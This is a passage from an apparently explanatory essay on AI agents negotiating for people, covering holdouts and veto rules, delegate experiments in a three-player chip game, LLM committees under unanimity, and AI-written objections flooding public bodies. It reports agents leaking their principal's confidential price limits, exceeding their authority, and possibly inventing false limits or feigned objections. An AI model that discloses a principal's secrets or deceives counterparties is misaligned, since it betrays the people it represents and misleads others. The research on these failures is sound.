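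Newer general models may already be firmer without special training. In the same price game, GPT-5.2 won 73% of the available gain for its principal and GPT-5.5 won 98.5%. Most of the evidence that models give way easily comes from older models and may be going out of date quickly.

However, reinforcement learning does not always make an agent tougher. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in two stages. The first stage, imitating example negotiations, roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. The second stage, reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, increased the number of deals again but reduced the models' share. They attribute this to how they scored outcomes. A company that sells negotiating agents would face a similar choice about what to reward,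 and its customers might never learn what it chose.

Bergemann and colleagues also held a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened far above its cost as a seller, then conceded in measured steps, and it won the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. The most accommodating buyer did worst on both measures. Firmness therefore doesn't have to mean fewer deals, at least between two parties when the firm side eventually concedes, which an agent that had truly hardened its principal's preference would not do.

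### When the other side will not move

If Ana's agent refuses to budge, the outcome depends on how the developer's agent responds. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents against an opponent that stonewalls. The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has agents negotiate refunds, medical bills, rents and private sales. The opponent follows a fixed script, so every model faces the same behaviour. An agent succeeds if it reaches a deal within its principal's limits, or walks away when no such deal exists, without exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information.

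Stonewalling opponents called their offers final. Companies and other institutions also claimed that there was no one to appeal to, although there always was, while individuals gave way after two firm rejections. Across 17 models, the average success rate fell from 38 per cent against a cooperative opponent to 29 per cent against a stonewalling one. Breaches of duty rose by only about 3 percentage points, so most of the fall probably came from agents missing deals they could have had. Against institutions, the agents appealed to someone higher up only 56 per cent of the time.

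A false claim of authority had almost no effect by itself. In another version of the test, the opponent cited an invented legal or policy limit but kept making concessions as usual, and the agents succeeded as often as they did against a cooperative opponent. This also suggests that calling a position fixed does little unless the agent making that claim stops making concessions.

Liu also ran a simple program that never conceded, and opponents walked away from it in 97 per cent of the scenarios. The scripted opponent walked away only from repeated demands well beyond anything it could accept, so the result is less discouraging for a holdout who asks for less. The same opponent would have paid Ana's 35, because the developer has 40 left.

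All 17 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Liu turned off or limited their step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might call more bluffs and keep secrets better. In these tests, agents revealed their principal's true limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. One agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit, added that its client needed at least $145, and got $145.

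This is the reverse of preference hardening, because the agent reveals a real limit instead of inventing a false one. A customer negotiating a single bill loses a few dollars this way, but a developer's agent could make the same mistake with five owners. If it tells each owner that it could pay up to 40 for one signature, and all five hold out for 40, they will be asking for a total of 200 from a project worth 100.

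## Three-person bargaining with an optional AI delegate

Every negotiation between language-model agents described so far had two sides. When three people bargain, an agent's offers can also help or harm someone who chose not to use one. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups of three with access to an AI system, and the groups gained most when the system could act by itself. This is the best evidence so far against the worry that delegation makes bargaining harsher. It mainly addresses the last of the four questions, what happens when everyone has access to an agent, but nobody in this game had a veto.

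### Trading chips

The game comes from an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Each player starts with ten red, ten blue, ten purple and ten green chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. The value of each other colour varies by player, between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. Players know only their own values.

The three players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer randomly picks one of them to make the trade. The game ends after nine turns, so each player makes three offers and answers six. Players cannot send each other messages.

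Trades create value because players value the chip colours differently. In one game that Qian and colleagues describe, a player who valued blue chips at $0.30 and red ones at $0.10 traded nine red for nine blue and was $1.80 better off.

Zhu and colleagues had each group play three times, in random order, with a different kind of help each time:

- The advisor recommended a move and gave a reason, and the player could send it, change it or ignore it.
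- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but could not stop it.

Players decided on every turn whether to use the AI's help, and could not see whether the others were using it. All three versions of the help ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with much the same instructions, so they differed mainly in how much control the player kept.

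| Help available | Participants who would choose it again | Group's share of the possible gain | Joint gain per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 54% | – |
| Coach | 15% | 56% | $2.82 |
| Advisor | 44% | 54% | $2.94 |
| Delegate | 19% | 62% | $3.20 |

The possible gain is the largest gain that a planner who knew everyone's values could have achieved without leaving anyone worse off. People liked the advisor best, often because it left them in charge, but groups with the advisor did no better than groups without AI.

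### Who gained from the delegate

Access to the delegate raised the group's share of the possible gain by 8.4 percentage points (p = 0.033). But this effect was not statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help against the same baseline (p = 0.10). The effects of the coach and the advisor were not significant even before the correction.

The baseline is also a little unreliable, because it comes from the people in the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues say the pay was identical, with a base of $10, but Qian and colleagues report a base of $4. The comparison with the advisor avoids this problem because the same people played both games. The delegate groups finished almost 8 points ahead in that comparison too.

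An early version of the paper said participants made their highest individual gains with the delegate. The latest version calls the individual gains only suggestive. Access to the delegate raised each player's gain by an estimated 2.8 points (p = 0.067), which is just the group's 8.4 points divided by three. The estimate for a player who delegated is 4.3 points, but this counts any benefit from the other two players' delegates as coming from the player's own.

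Surprisingly, in games where an AI delegate was available, players who made all their own offers gained 21.6 per cent more than players in the baseline, and slightly more than players who delegated. If the same held for land deals, neighbours who negotiated for themselves would profit from Ana having an agent.

This figure was also not statistically significant (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction), and people chose whether to delegate, so those who didn't may have been better traders. Zhu and colleagues give a good reason to suspect this. The advisor games contained about as many valuable trades that began as AI proposals, but players who made their own offers in those games did no better than the baseline. A player's gain also did not rise noticeably with the number of offers that the other two made with AI.

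The 21.6 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that delegates help players who don't have one, but better evidence that delegates did not enrich their users at those players' expense, since that should have left those players worse off.

### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's lead to what they call the human filter. On their own, people tend to propose small, even swaps. The model proposed larger trades, of about 12 to 13 chips instead of 10. Only the delegate could offer these to the other players without a person intervening first.

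Players asked the advisor for help with only 55 per cent of their offers. When they asked, they changed its recommendation 29 per cent of the time, and were more likely to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. The coach had even less influence. About 70 per cent of players sent their original offer after getting its comments, and players kept their first answer to someone else's offer 96 per cent of the time.

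Haste may explain some of this. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond. Drafting an offer, waiting for the coach and redrafting could take 40 seconds.

The filter probably doesn't explain everything. When players changed a recommendation, the trade shrank by only about half a chip on average, and trades were slightly larger in the advisor games than in the delegate games. Offers people made themselves also produced more joint gain in the delegate games ($3.11 per trade) than in the advisor games ($2.68). Filtering can't explain that difference, because no AI had drafted those offers. Players may have copied the bold offers they saw, or better traders may have been more likely to keep making their own.

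The filter hurt players in this game because the model's proposals were usually good for both sides, but it could help in a land deal. If Ana's agent drafts a message refusing 15 and demanding 35, and she has to read it before it goes out, she may think of her neighbours and lower the demand to 20. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that modest offers, like the even swaps people preferred, can build trust among people who will deal with each other again, which a game between strangers doesn't reward.

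### The same total by different routes

A group's total gain is weak evidence of how its members bargained. Qian and colleagues had 216 people play the game in groups of three, then had language models play from the same starting positions, also in groups of their own kind. A third set of groups consisted of copies of a program written specially for the game. The program started with every possible combination of the other players' values, ruled out those that didn't fit each acceptance or refusal, and made the offer with the highest expected gain for itself.

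These are the results for the version with four colours, which Zhu and colleagues also used:

| Players | Group's share of the possible gain | Chips given per chip received, in accepted offers | Proposer's gain per accepted offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 1.17 | $1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 1.75 | $0.37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 1.44 | $0.40 |
| Special program | 73% | 0.97 | $3.54 |

People and GPT-4o reached the same total, but people mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o gave away far more than it received. This did little harm when it bargained with copies of itself, because they made generous offers too. It would probably have done badly against someone who asked for more and gave less. Like the sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, it would have made a poor holdout.

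The special program did best even though it asked for a lot and was often refused. This may support making tough offers, since a refusal used up only one turn and the program could adjust its next offer. When answering offers, however, it accepted anything that left it better off, so the groups that gained most were made up of players who never held out.

Qian and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the delegate, and its offers were cautious. About 90 per cent of them swapped one chip for one chip. Zhu and colleagues then instructed the model to avoid very conservative trades, giving one for one as the example, and groups made up entirely of their agent reached 59.5 per cent of the possible gain. Much of the delegate's less cautious trading seems to have come from these instructions.

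### A refusal that blocks nothing

A trade in the chip game needs acceptance from only one of the two players who receive the offer. If a player turns down a trade worth $1 hoping for $2, the other player can take it, and the one who refused gets nothing. The player who gained $1.80 from nine blue chips would have gained $2.00 from the next offer, but no longer had enough red chips to accept it. Waiting would have earned the player 20 cents more, but only by luck, because refusing the first offer put no pressure on anyone to improve it.

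Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2009), in *Fairness, errors and the power of competition*, found that adding just one competitor to the two-person ultimatum game greatly changed the offers that people accepted. *On the Impact of Quotas and Decision Rules in Ultimatum Collective Bargaining* (2015) found that veto power also matters, since proposers treated two groups of recipients evenly only if both could block the deal.

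The acceptance rates give a rough idea of how much the rule matters. In the delegate games, 48 per cent of offers led to a trade. If the two responders were equally likely to accept and decided independently, each accepted about 28 per cent of the time, because

1 − (1 − 0.28)^2 ≈ 0.48.

If every trade had needed the agreement of both of the other players, only 0.28^2, or 8 per cent, would have gone through. Many of the refusals were probably sincere, since a swap of red for blue is no use to a player who prefers blue. People who needed both players to agree would also have made different offers. But the calculation shows how many refusals the chip game can tolerate, whereas a single refusal would block a land deal that needs all five owners to agree.

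The experiment also provides little evidence about refusals by an agent. People used the delegate for 49 per cent of their offers but only 26 per cent of their replies, and they used it less for replies as the game went on. Replies matter more in Ana's case, because the developer makes the offers and her power lies in her reply.

Whether a delegate refuses more often than its principal would is still unknown. Zhu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 40 per cent with the advisor's help and 50 per cent without it, and conclude that people who used the advisor refused more. But the two rates cover 729 cases in all, which is the number of offers made in the advisor games, and there were twice as many replies. The rates must therefore show how often offers were accepted when the proposer did or did not use the advisor.

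### Whose instructions the delegate followed

Players could switch the delegate on or off but could not instruct it. Its instructions were to "secure the maximum possible surplus" for the player and to propose trades that the others were likely to accept, so a player who wanted to press the other two for more could not tell it to. The experiment therefore can't show whether people demand more through an agent, or whether an agent turns their instructions into tougher demands. The agent also could not invent a limit or feign an objection, because there were no messages.

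The game also favoured a cooperative agent because players could increase the total by finding better swaps. In this respect it was more like the trading games in which Pan and colleagues' agents gained nothing from having a user than like the division of a fixed sum. If the developer offers the five owners a flat price for the site, they are dividing a fixed sum, and no proposal will increase it.

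The other players also didn't know when they were dealing with an AI, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefits might vanish if they knew. This concern is reasonable, since de Melo and colleagues found that people offered less to an agent representing a person than to the person directly.

To win over users who dislike giving up control, Zhu and colleagues suggest letting them set limits before they delegate. The user would choose a minimum gain, and ordinary code would block any trade below it, whatever the language model proposed. This would protect people from a careless agent. But if Ana could visibly lock the setting until the developer's deadline, it would serve her as well as her lawyer's instructions did.

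### Changing the game to test holdouts

The essential change would be to require both responders to accept. A swap between two players gives the third no reason to agree, so each offer would have to include something for everyone. Green chips could serve as money, since they are worth the same to all three players, and a responder could ask for a specific number of them in return for accepting.

Suppose a package would bring the proposer $3 and each responder $1. One responder could demand four more green chips, worth $2, and the proposer would still come out $1 ahead. If both responders made the same demand, the proposer would lose $1 by agreeing, and the package would fail even though its original terms would have benefited all three.

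In the chip game, unlike in a real land dispute, the researchers set everyone's values, so they would know whether a player who refused an offer was avoiding a loss or turning down a gain. A player might still turn down a gain by mistake or out of fairness, but a refusal followed by a demand for green chips would be fairly clear evidence of a holdout. If players could also send messages, the researchers could count how many stated objections were false.

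Players should write their own instructions, and the researchers should randomly assign who bargains by hand and who must delegate. Zhu and colleagues call for compulsory delegation to separate the effect of the agent from the effect of who chooses to use one. Some groups would bargain over packages that need both responders to accept, and others over packages that take effect for whoever accepts, even if only one does. If agents make holdouts more common, delegation should reduce the joint gain more when both must accept than when one acceptance is enough.

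Such an experiment would have to be large. Zhu and colleagues could barely detect an effect of 8 points with 81 groups, and a difference between two such effects is harder to detect than either effect alone.

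## Committees that must be unanimous, human and artificial

People hold out without software, so an agent matters only if it changes how often they do so or what it costs. Economists have studied ordinary holdouts in two kinds of laboratory experiment, one with committees that divide a sum of money and the other with buyers who need several plots of land. The participants had no agents, so the results provide a baseline for two of the four questions: whether pressing harder pays and what happens when everyone does it. A more recent study used copies of a language model as the committee members.

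### Three people and a shrinking sum

Buchanan and Tullock expected people to bargain harder when each of them has a veto, though people might also hesitate to refuse a deal if a single refusal would sink it. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested the idea with 48 Oxford students in groups of three, each group dividing £20. In each round, everyone proposed a division and voted on all three proposals, and the computer then picked one proposal to count. If that proposal had failed, the sum shrank by a tenth and a new round began. For half the students, a proposal needed two votes to pass, and for the other half it needed all three.

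In the first round, 87 per cent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Some gap would appear even if people voted the same way under both rules, because three yes votes are harder to get than two. But the students also voted differently. In theory, a person who refuses can expect about 30 per cent of the original sum from the next round. When offered about that much, 64 per cent refused under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. About 90 per cent accepted better offers under either rule.

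Miller and Vanberg think the reason is that refusing is risky under majority rule, while a person with a veto can refuse and wait. By the last ten games, more than three quarters of majority-rule proposals gave one person nothing, so anyone who turned down a poor offer might be left out of the next one.

Students who refused an offer under unanimity gained very little by waiting. In 22 cases, a student refused a proposal that the computer had picked to count. These students had been offered an average of 28 per cent of £20, and in the next round they were offered 32 per cent of £18. Their average offer therefore rose from £5.60 to £5.76, while the delay cost the group £2.

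The delay might have come from the rigid procedure, in which people could vote only on formal proposals. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, therefore let 105 people in Vienna bargain in real time over €30. Anyone could click on a possible division at any moment, and a division became final once enough people had kept it selected for five seconds. The sum shrank by a tenth every ten seconds.

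| Result | Majority rule | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| First-round proposals that passed (Oxford) | 87% | 70% |
| Games settled within ten seconds (Vienna) | 75% | 54% |
| Average time to a deal (Vienna) | 8 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Share of the money lost to delay (Vienna) | 4% | 15% |

Ninety per cent of the unanimous games ended in an equal split, so most of the delay did not change how the sum was divided. Tremewan and Vanberg estimate that a player who always clicked on more than a third for themselves would earn, on average, 8 percentage points less of the original sum than one who always clicked on a third. Asking for less than a third reduced earnings even more.

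A few holdouts did get more. In 19 games someone received more than a third, and 18 of those deals came after the first ten seconds. Most of these players had never clicked on a share of a third or less. (A footnote in the paper assigns these games to majority rule, but the number fits only the unanimous games.) They usually got five twelfths of the money left. Because the money shrank by a tenth every ten seconds, that share was worth more than an immediate third only if the other two players gave in within 30 seconds.

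Larger groups make agreement harder, though perhaps not in the way Buchanan and Tullock expected. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule, but unanimity added no more delay than it did in small groups. Unanimity is also not always the more wasteful rule. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022), the sum being divided could grow if people waited, and majority rule could waste money because people hurried into a deal for fear of being left out of a later one.

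Nobody in the Oxford or Vienna experiments could sincerely object to a positive offer, because everyone got nothing if they failed to agree. An equal split was also the obvious answer, as it was for Chlaß and Miettinen's pairs, but it isn't obvious for landowners whose costs differ and are hidden from the buyer.

### Buyers who offer too little

Laboratory studies of land deals have generally found that sellers hold out and profit from it. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that holding out was common in all six versions of its game and profitable on average. Both sides opened more aggressively when they had several rounds to bargain, but nearly all of those deals eventually went through. *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl* (Swope, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009), a related experiment with one to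 four sellers, found that the buyer earned less as the number of sellers rose.

Winn and McCarter (2016) point out in *Who's Holding Out?* that sellers in most of these experiments had a cost of selling but got nothing for keeping their land, so they could earn money only by insisting on a price above cost. That makes ordinary bargaining hard to distinguish from holding out. In Winn and McCarter's own experiment, sellers who kept their land earned its value.

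Each buyer needed two plots, and two sellers privately valued theirs at anywhere from 50 to 100 points. The pair was worth between 100 and 250 to the buyer, who made each seller a private offer in up to five rounds. Every failed round cost all three people 5 per cent of their earnings. If sellers accept anything above their own value, a buyer who values the pair at V and has one chance to offer each seller β can expect to earn

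(V − 2β) × ((β − 50) / 50)^2.

The first part is the profit if both accept, and the second is the chance that both do. The best offer is (V + 50) / 3, or 75 for the average buyer.

Buyers' opening offers averaged 58.6 and their final offers only 69.5, with 60 per cent of the final offers below the benchmark. In 22.6 per cent of cases, sellers refused an offer that would have benefited them. Nine of the 32 deals worth doing failed, and in four of those no seller had turned down a profitable offer. Winn and McCarter conclude that buyers caused more of the trouble than sellers did.

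That conclusion is probably too favorable to the sellers. An opening offer of 58.6 is profitable for only about one seller in six, because the rest value their land more highly. Most sellers therefore had no profitable offer to refuse at first, and more of them might have held out if the buyers had offered more. The benchmark also assumes a single round, whereas a buyer with four more chances has good reason to start low. Sellers also presumably accepted some of the low final offers, and those should not count as failures by the buyer.

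Winn and McCarter also tried two remedies. In one version the buyer could turn to a substitute plot worth 80 per cent as much as the pair. In another the buyer could force a sale, after which both sides spent money to influence the price, as they would in court.

| Version | Sellers who refused a profitable offer | Total value lost, counting land that sellers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Both plots needed | 22.6% | 18.1% |
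| Substitute available | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Forced sale allowed | 4.3% | 18.6% |

The accepted version of the paper, Winn and McCarter (2017), gives slightly different losses of 18.8, 10.1 and 19.4 per cent. Forcing sales nearly ended the delays, but disputes over price cancelled out the savings. An inferior substitute discouraged holdouts about as well and wasted less.

With only two sellers, a refusal usually meant delay rather than failure. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reports that deals failed 9.8 per cent of the time on average across earlier experiments, and 59.4 per cent of the time in the worst case. In the study's own experiment, buyers needed four plots and had to pay for any they bought, even if they never completed the set. According to the Mercatus Center, which published the study, buyers in the basic version got all four only half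 the time. Some of those deals should have failed, since about a fifth of the buyers would have valued the land less than its owners did.

In another version, owners had to declare a price at which they would have to sell, and they paid tax on that price. This more than doubled the gains from trade, even though more owners asked for a price above what their land was worth to them.

A seller who refuses a profitable offer is betting that a better one will follow. *That's my final offer!* (Swope, Cadigan and Schmitt, 2014) explains when that bet makes sense. In its model, some sellers refuse anything below a fixed minimum, while others do whatever earns them the most. Buyers raise their offers over time to win over the first group, and the second group waits to collect the increase. Buyers would have no reason to raise their offers if every seller were known to belong to the second group, and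 nobody would be waiting for the increase if every seller had a fixed minimum. Ana's demand for 35 therefore works best on a street where somebody else really does have a workshop that can't operate beside a building site.

### One offer and three binding votes

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied committees made up of three copies of the same language model. Each copy represented a group and was told to earn it as many points as possible. One copy, the proposer, picked a plan from a menu, and then all three voted. If too few voted yes, every group received its fallback.

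In the main experiments, all three had to vote yes. Before the proposer chose, one of the others could publicly ask for a plan. This was always the party that stood to lose from the plan that paid the proposer most. One of the menus looked like this (the totals are added here):

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Groups that gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 | 169 |
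| P2 | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 | 181 |
| P3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 125 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 | 154 |

The requesting party asked for P1, which would have left everyone better off. The proposer offered P2 instead. P2 would have given the requesting party 9 points less than the fallback, so it voted no, and all three groups got the fallback.

The requesting party had asked for a plan, P4, from which everyone would gain, but the proposer never put it to a vote. A record of the vote alone would therefore make the requesting party look like the obstacle. The proposer could have reached a deal without being generous, because P4 would have given its own group 57 points, more than P1 would have and 16 more than the 41 it ended up with.

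P2 creates the most value of the four plans. If the points had been money, the proposer could have given 10 of its 77 to the requesting party, and all three groups would have been better off than under the fallback. Ali's representatives could not make payments, but a developer can. He can use them to resolve a sincere objection, though the prospect of payment also gives Ana a reason to object when the plan would not harm her.

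### What each rule let through

Ali first compared voting rules with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In 12 games with conflicting interests, the menu had eight plans, only one of which benefited everybody. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two replied with counteroffers, and the proposer then made a final offer. Ali ran this last step twice under each rule, once showing the proposer only which plans the others had named and once also showing their messages. That gave 24 final offers per rule.

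Majority rule passed 15 of the 24 plans, and each of them left one group worse off than the fallback. Unanimity passed only two, both of which benefited all three groups. This is a small example of Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off, since the veto prevented all of the harm but also blocked most of the deals. Judging by the votes cast under majority rule, none of those 15 plans would have passed if they had needed three votes.

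Under unanimity, the good plan rarely passed because proposers rarely put it to a vote, not because of the veto. They proposed it in only two of 24 attempts, and it passed both times. Choosing plans at random would have put it forward about three times. None of the 24 counteroffers from the other two representatives named it either.

GPT-4.1 had no such trouble in six further games where one plan was best for everyone. That plan passed every time under both rules.

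### Counting who gains

Ali suspected that proposers were failing to work out which plans could pass. To test this, he ran 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight Chinese model, using four-plan menus like the one above. Two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the number of groups that would gain from each plan, which can be worked out from the payoffs.

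A deal that benefited everyone passed in 31 of the 60 games when the proposer saw the counts and in 6 when it didn't, a difference of 41.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games the deal passed only with the counts, and in one game it passed only without them. An earlier set of 60 games showed a larger increase, from 1 to 37, but there only the proposer with the counts got the reminder about three votes.

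Even 31 is a poor result. Two of the four plans on each menu benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them about 30 times, and one that always proposed the requested plan would have done so all 60 times. A self-interested proposer that understood the rule would always have picked the equivalent of P4, the plan that gave it the most without drawing a veto. Qwen picked that plan 14 times with the counts and twice without them. The counts mainly reduced how often Qwen made an offer that was bound to fail, and it still did so in 29 of the 60 games.

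The voters made no such mistakes. They approved all 37 offers that would have benefited everyone. The requesting party would have lost points under each of the other 83, and it vetoed every one. The earlier set of games had the same pattern, with 38 approvals and 82 vetoes.

This perfect voting is less impressive because Ali chose the model partly for passing a screening test that included rejecting losing offers. A smaller model that narrowly failed the test never played. The voters also saw a direct comparison between their own payoff and the fallback. The requesting party asked for a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games, but that plan also paid it the most, so its requests aren't evidence of goodwill.

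Both models were well behind the best available in late 2026, and a stronger proposer might not need the counts. In each of Ali's studies, one model played every role, so a committee of different models might fail in other ways.

### Vetoes without holdouts

All 83 vetoes were sincere objections, the kind that a unanimity rule exists to protect.

None of this tests whether agents hold out. Ali's representatives voted once on one final offer, so refusing a good plan would only have brought them the fallback. They couldn't name a price or wait for a better offer in a later round. Feigning an objection would also have been pointless, because the proposer could see everyone's true payoffs. Ana, however, can name a price, and the developer can come back with more money. She can also feign an objection, because he doesn't know whether her true cost is 10 or 35.

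People sometimes refuse a profitable final offer, as in the ultimatum game, and de Melo and colleagues found that people who programmed an agent refused such offers more often. Qwen voters never refused one, but they saw only their own payoffs, so they couldn't tell whether another group was getting far more.

Ali's result is still useful to anyone investigating a failed plan. If a developer's agent offers every owner 15 and an owner with a true cost of 35 refuses, that owner will look stubborn in the record, although the agent's offer was too low. Winn and McCarter's buyers caused some failures in much the same way. Before blaming a holdout, an investigator needs to know whether the refused offer would have left that party better off, which Ali could look up but a city council usually can't.

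Asking for requests first would have worked perfectly in Ali's games, where a request could only name a plan and everyone knew what each plan was worth. With private costs, the same procedure would encourage exaggeration, and Ana would request 35.

Earlier work with language models came closer to real bargaining. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) had several agents negotiate over many issues at once, in games where some parties held a veto and some agents were told to be greedy. Such instructions can show how one difficult agent affects a group, but not whether people would write them or whether an agent would become greedy without them. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, report that models of GPT-4's class negotiated reasonably well in these games without special training, but that the results proved sensitive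 to the model and set-up in a later attempt to reproduce them. In their own three-party task, only 4.2 per cent of trials succeeded, too few to support any conclusion about how the agents bargained.

### A test of the whole claim

Changing the chip game so that both responders must accept would show whether delegation makes unanimous deals harder to reach. A land experiment could also trace how one person's wishes affect whether the project goes ahead. It would need one developer, five owners, several rounds of offers and a small loss for each round of delay.

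The researchers would draw each owner's cost at random and show it only to that owner. Most costs would be about 10, but a few would be 35 or more. By Swope, Cadigan and Schmitt's reasoning, this mixture matters because a developer who knew everyone's cost was 10 would have no reason to raise his offer. As in the modified chip game, the researchers could tell sincere refusals from strategic ones, and here they could also check every claim about dust.

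A random draw would assign each group of owners to one of three ways of bargaining. Some groups would write to the developer themselves, and others would instruct a language-model agent in their own words. The rest would bargain without an agent but write down a plan first, since de Melo and colleagues found that planning ahead explained most of the toughness of programmed agents. Within each of the three sets, some developers would need all five plots and others any four.

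Owners can hold out only if the developer's offers are high enough to be worth accepting. In some groups, a script should play the developer and raise its offers on a fixed schedule until they exceed nearly every owner's cost, so that all owners get the same opportunity to hold out, however they bargain. In the other groups, a person should play the developer, because a script can't show whether real buyers would pay holdouts more or walk away.

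Each of the four questions would then have its own measurement:

- Comparing the prices that owners name in person with those in their instructions would show whether people ask for more through an agent.
- Comparing the instructions with the agent's messages would show whether it turned a flexible preference into a fixed limit or invented a reason.
- Owners' earnings, with failed deals counted as zero gain, would show whether the extra pressure paid.
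- The share of worthwhile projects that failed would show what happened when everyone had an agent. If agents create holdouts, the extra failures should occur mainly when the developer needs all five plots, and should follow refusals of offers above the owner's cost.

Letting some owners meet the developer face to face before bargaining would also be worthwhile. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem While Preserving Property Rights* (Schäfer, 2017) suggests that people dislike lying to an identifiable victim, and that this reluctance might be used to prevent holdouts. If so, an agent that negotiates for an owner could remove one of the few restraints on holding out.

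Cost is probably the main reason nobody has run such an experiment. Winn and McCarter's buyers completed 72 per cent of worthwhile deals. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 55 per cent, an experiment would need about 120 groups with agents and 120 without. It would need about 240 groups in each of four conditions to show that delegation reduces success by 17 points more when all five must sign than when four are enough. With six people in a group, that is nearly 6,000 participants, not counting the groups that plan in advance. Having each person play several rounds with new partners would reduce the number, and using a scripted developer would save one person per group.

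## AI-written objections to public bodies

Nobody has run that experiment, but people already use AI to object to housing plans, tax valuations and benefit decisions. The results appear in court statistics and in accounts from the officials who have to read these objections.

AI could change these disputes in three ways. More people may object, because objecting takes less work. Each objection may take longer to answer, because a chatbot writes ten pages where a person would have written one. Objectors may also refuse terms they would once have accepted. Only this last change is tougher bargaining, and there is much less evidence of it than of longer and more numerous objections.

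None of these objectors has a veto. A council can approve a block of flats despite 500 letters of protest, and a court can dismiss a claim of any length. The developer needs Ana's signature, but the man across the road can only delay him and make the project more expensive.

### Eighty-four surges in demand

The broadest survey is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. It counts ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

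The researchers used a language model to search 13 areas of government in 12 countries and listed 2,288 services that might be affected. They counted a service as a case only if AI could plausibly make it easier to use, demand for it had changed in a way consistent with that, and a government body or another reputable source had publicly linked the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 countries. Officials linked the change to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources, such as news outlets and legal publications, did so in the other 26.

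In 87 per cent of the cases, AI's main role was to write legally sophisticated text cheaply. People almost always did the rest by hand, including submitting the text. These systems are therefore closer to a ghostwriter for Ana than to an agent that negotiates for her. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 cases where both happened.

The survey can't show that AI caused any of this. Demand for public services also depends on the economy and on changes in policy. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The selection also favours cases where AI leaves visible traces. An official may recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter, but can't tell from a ticked box whether AI was used.

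Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI were not involved, officials in many countries and services would all have had to make the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but those officials have been reading similar news stories about chatbots, so their judgements may not be very independent.

### Why cheaper objections are longer and more numerous

People tend to object when the expected benefit is worth more to them than the time and money they would spend. Suppose a resident would pay £2,000 to avoid a new building next door and thinks an objection has a one in twenty chance of stopping it. Objecting is then worth £100 to her. If it would take two evenings of reading planning policy, and she would want £150 for those evenings, she stays silent. If she can buy an objection letter for £45, she objects, even though she is no more stubborn and dislikes the building no more than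 before.

Schmitz and colleagues divide the burdens of dealing with government into learning the rules, completing the paperwork and putting up with the stress. A chatbot can reduce all three. Earlier technology had similar effects. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33 per cent.

Objections also get longer because adding a page takes the sender almost no effort, while the recipient still has to read it. German social courts received some letters of more than 4,000 pages.

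By late 2026, British councils were reporting both changes. In November, Newport City Council described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that was "only growing" (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). *Hi, how can I help?* (Stein, 2026) reports that AI tools have brought the London borough of Lewisham more cases, longer cases and a few out-of-place references to "Federal Criminals". Also in November, TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* described an "AI clog" at public bodies whose workloads were growing without extra budget.

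Freedom of information (FOI) requests to UK government bodies rose from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to over 24,000 in 2025. An article in Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, suggests a link to AI but notes that nobody knows what share of the requests AI wrote. *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), from the regulator, the ICO, also describes a rise in volume and complexity, with some requests misquoting the law. Staff can see that requests have got longer, but they can't easily tell how many of the senders would have written without AI.

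A chatbot can also talk people out of objecting. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. The research found that AI was more likely to steer unhappy clients away from complaining than towards it. The same may not be true of complaints to councils, but counting only the letters that arrive misses any that a chatbot advised people not to send.

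### A planning objection for £45

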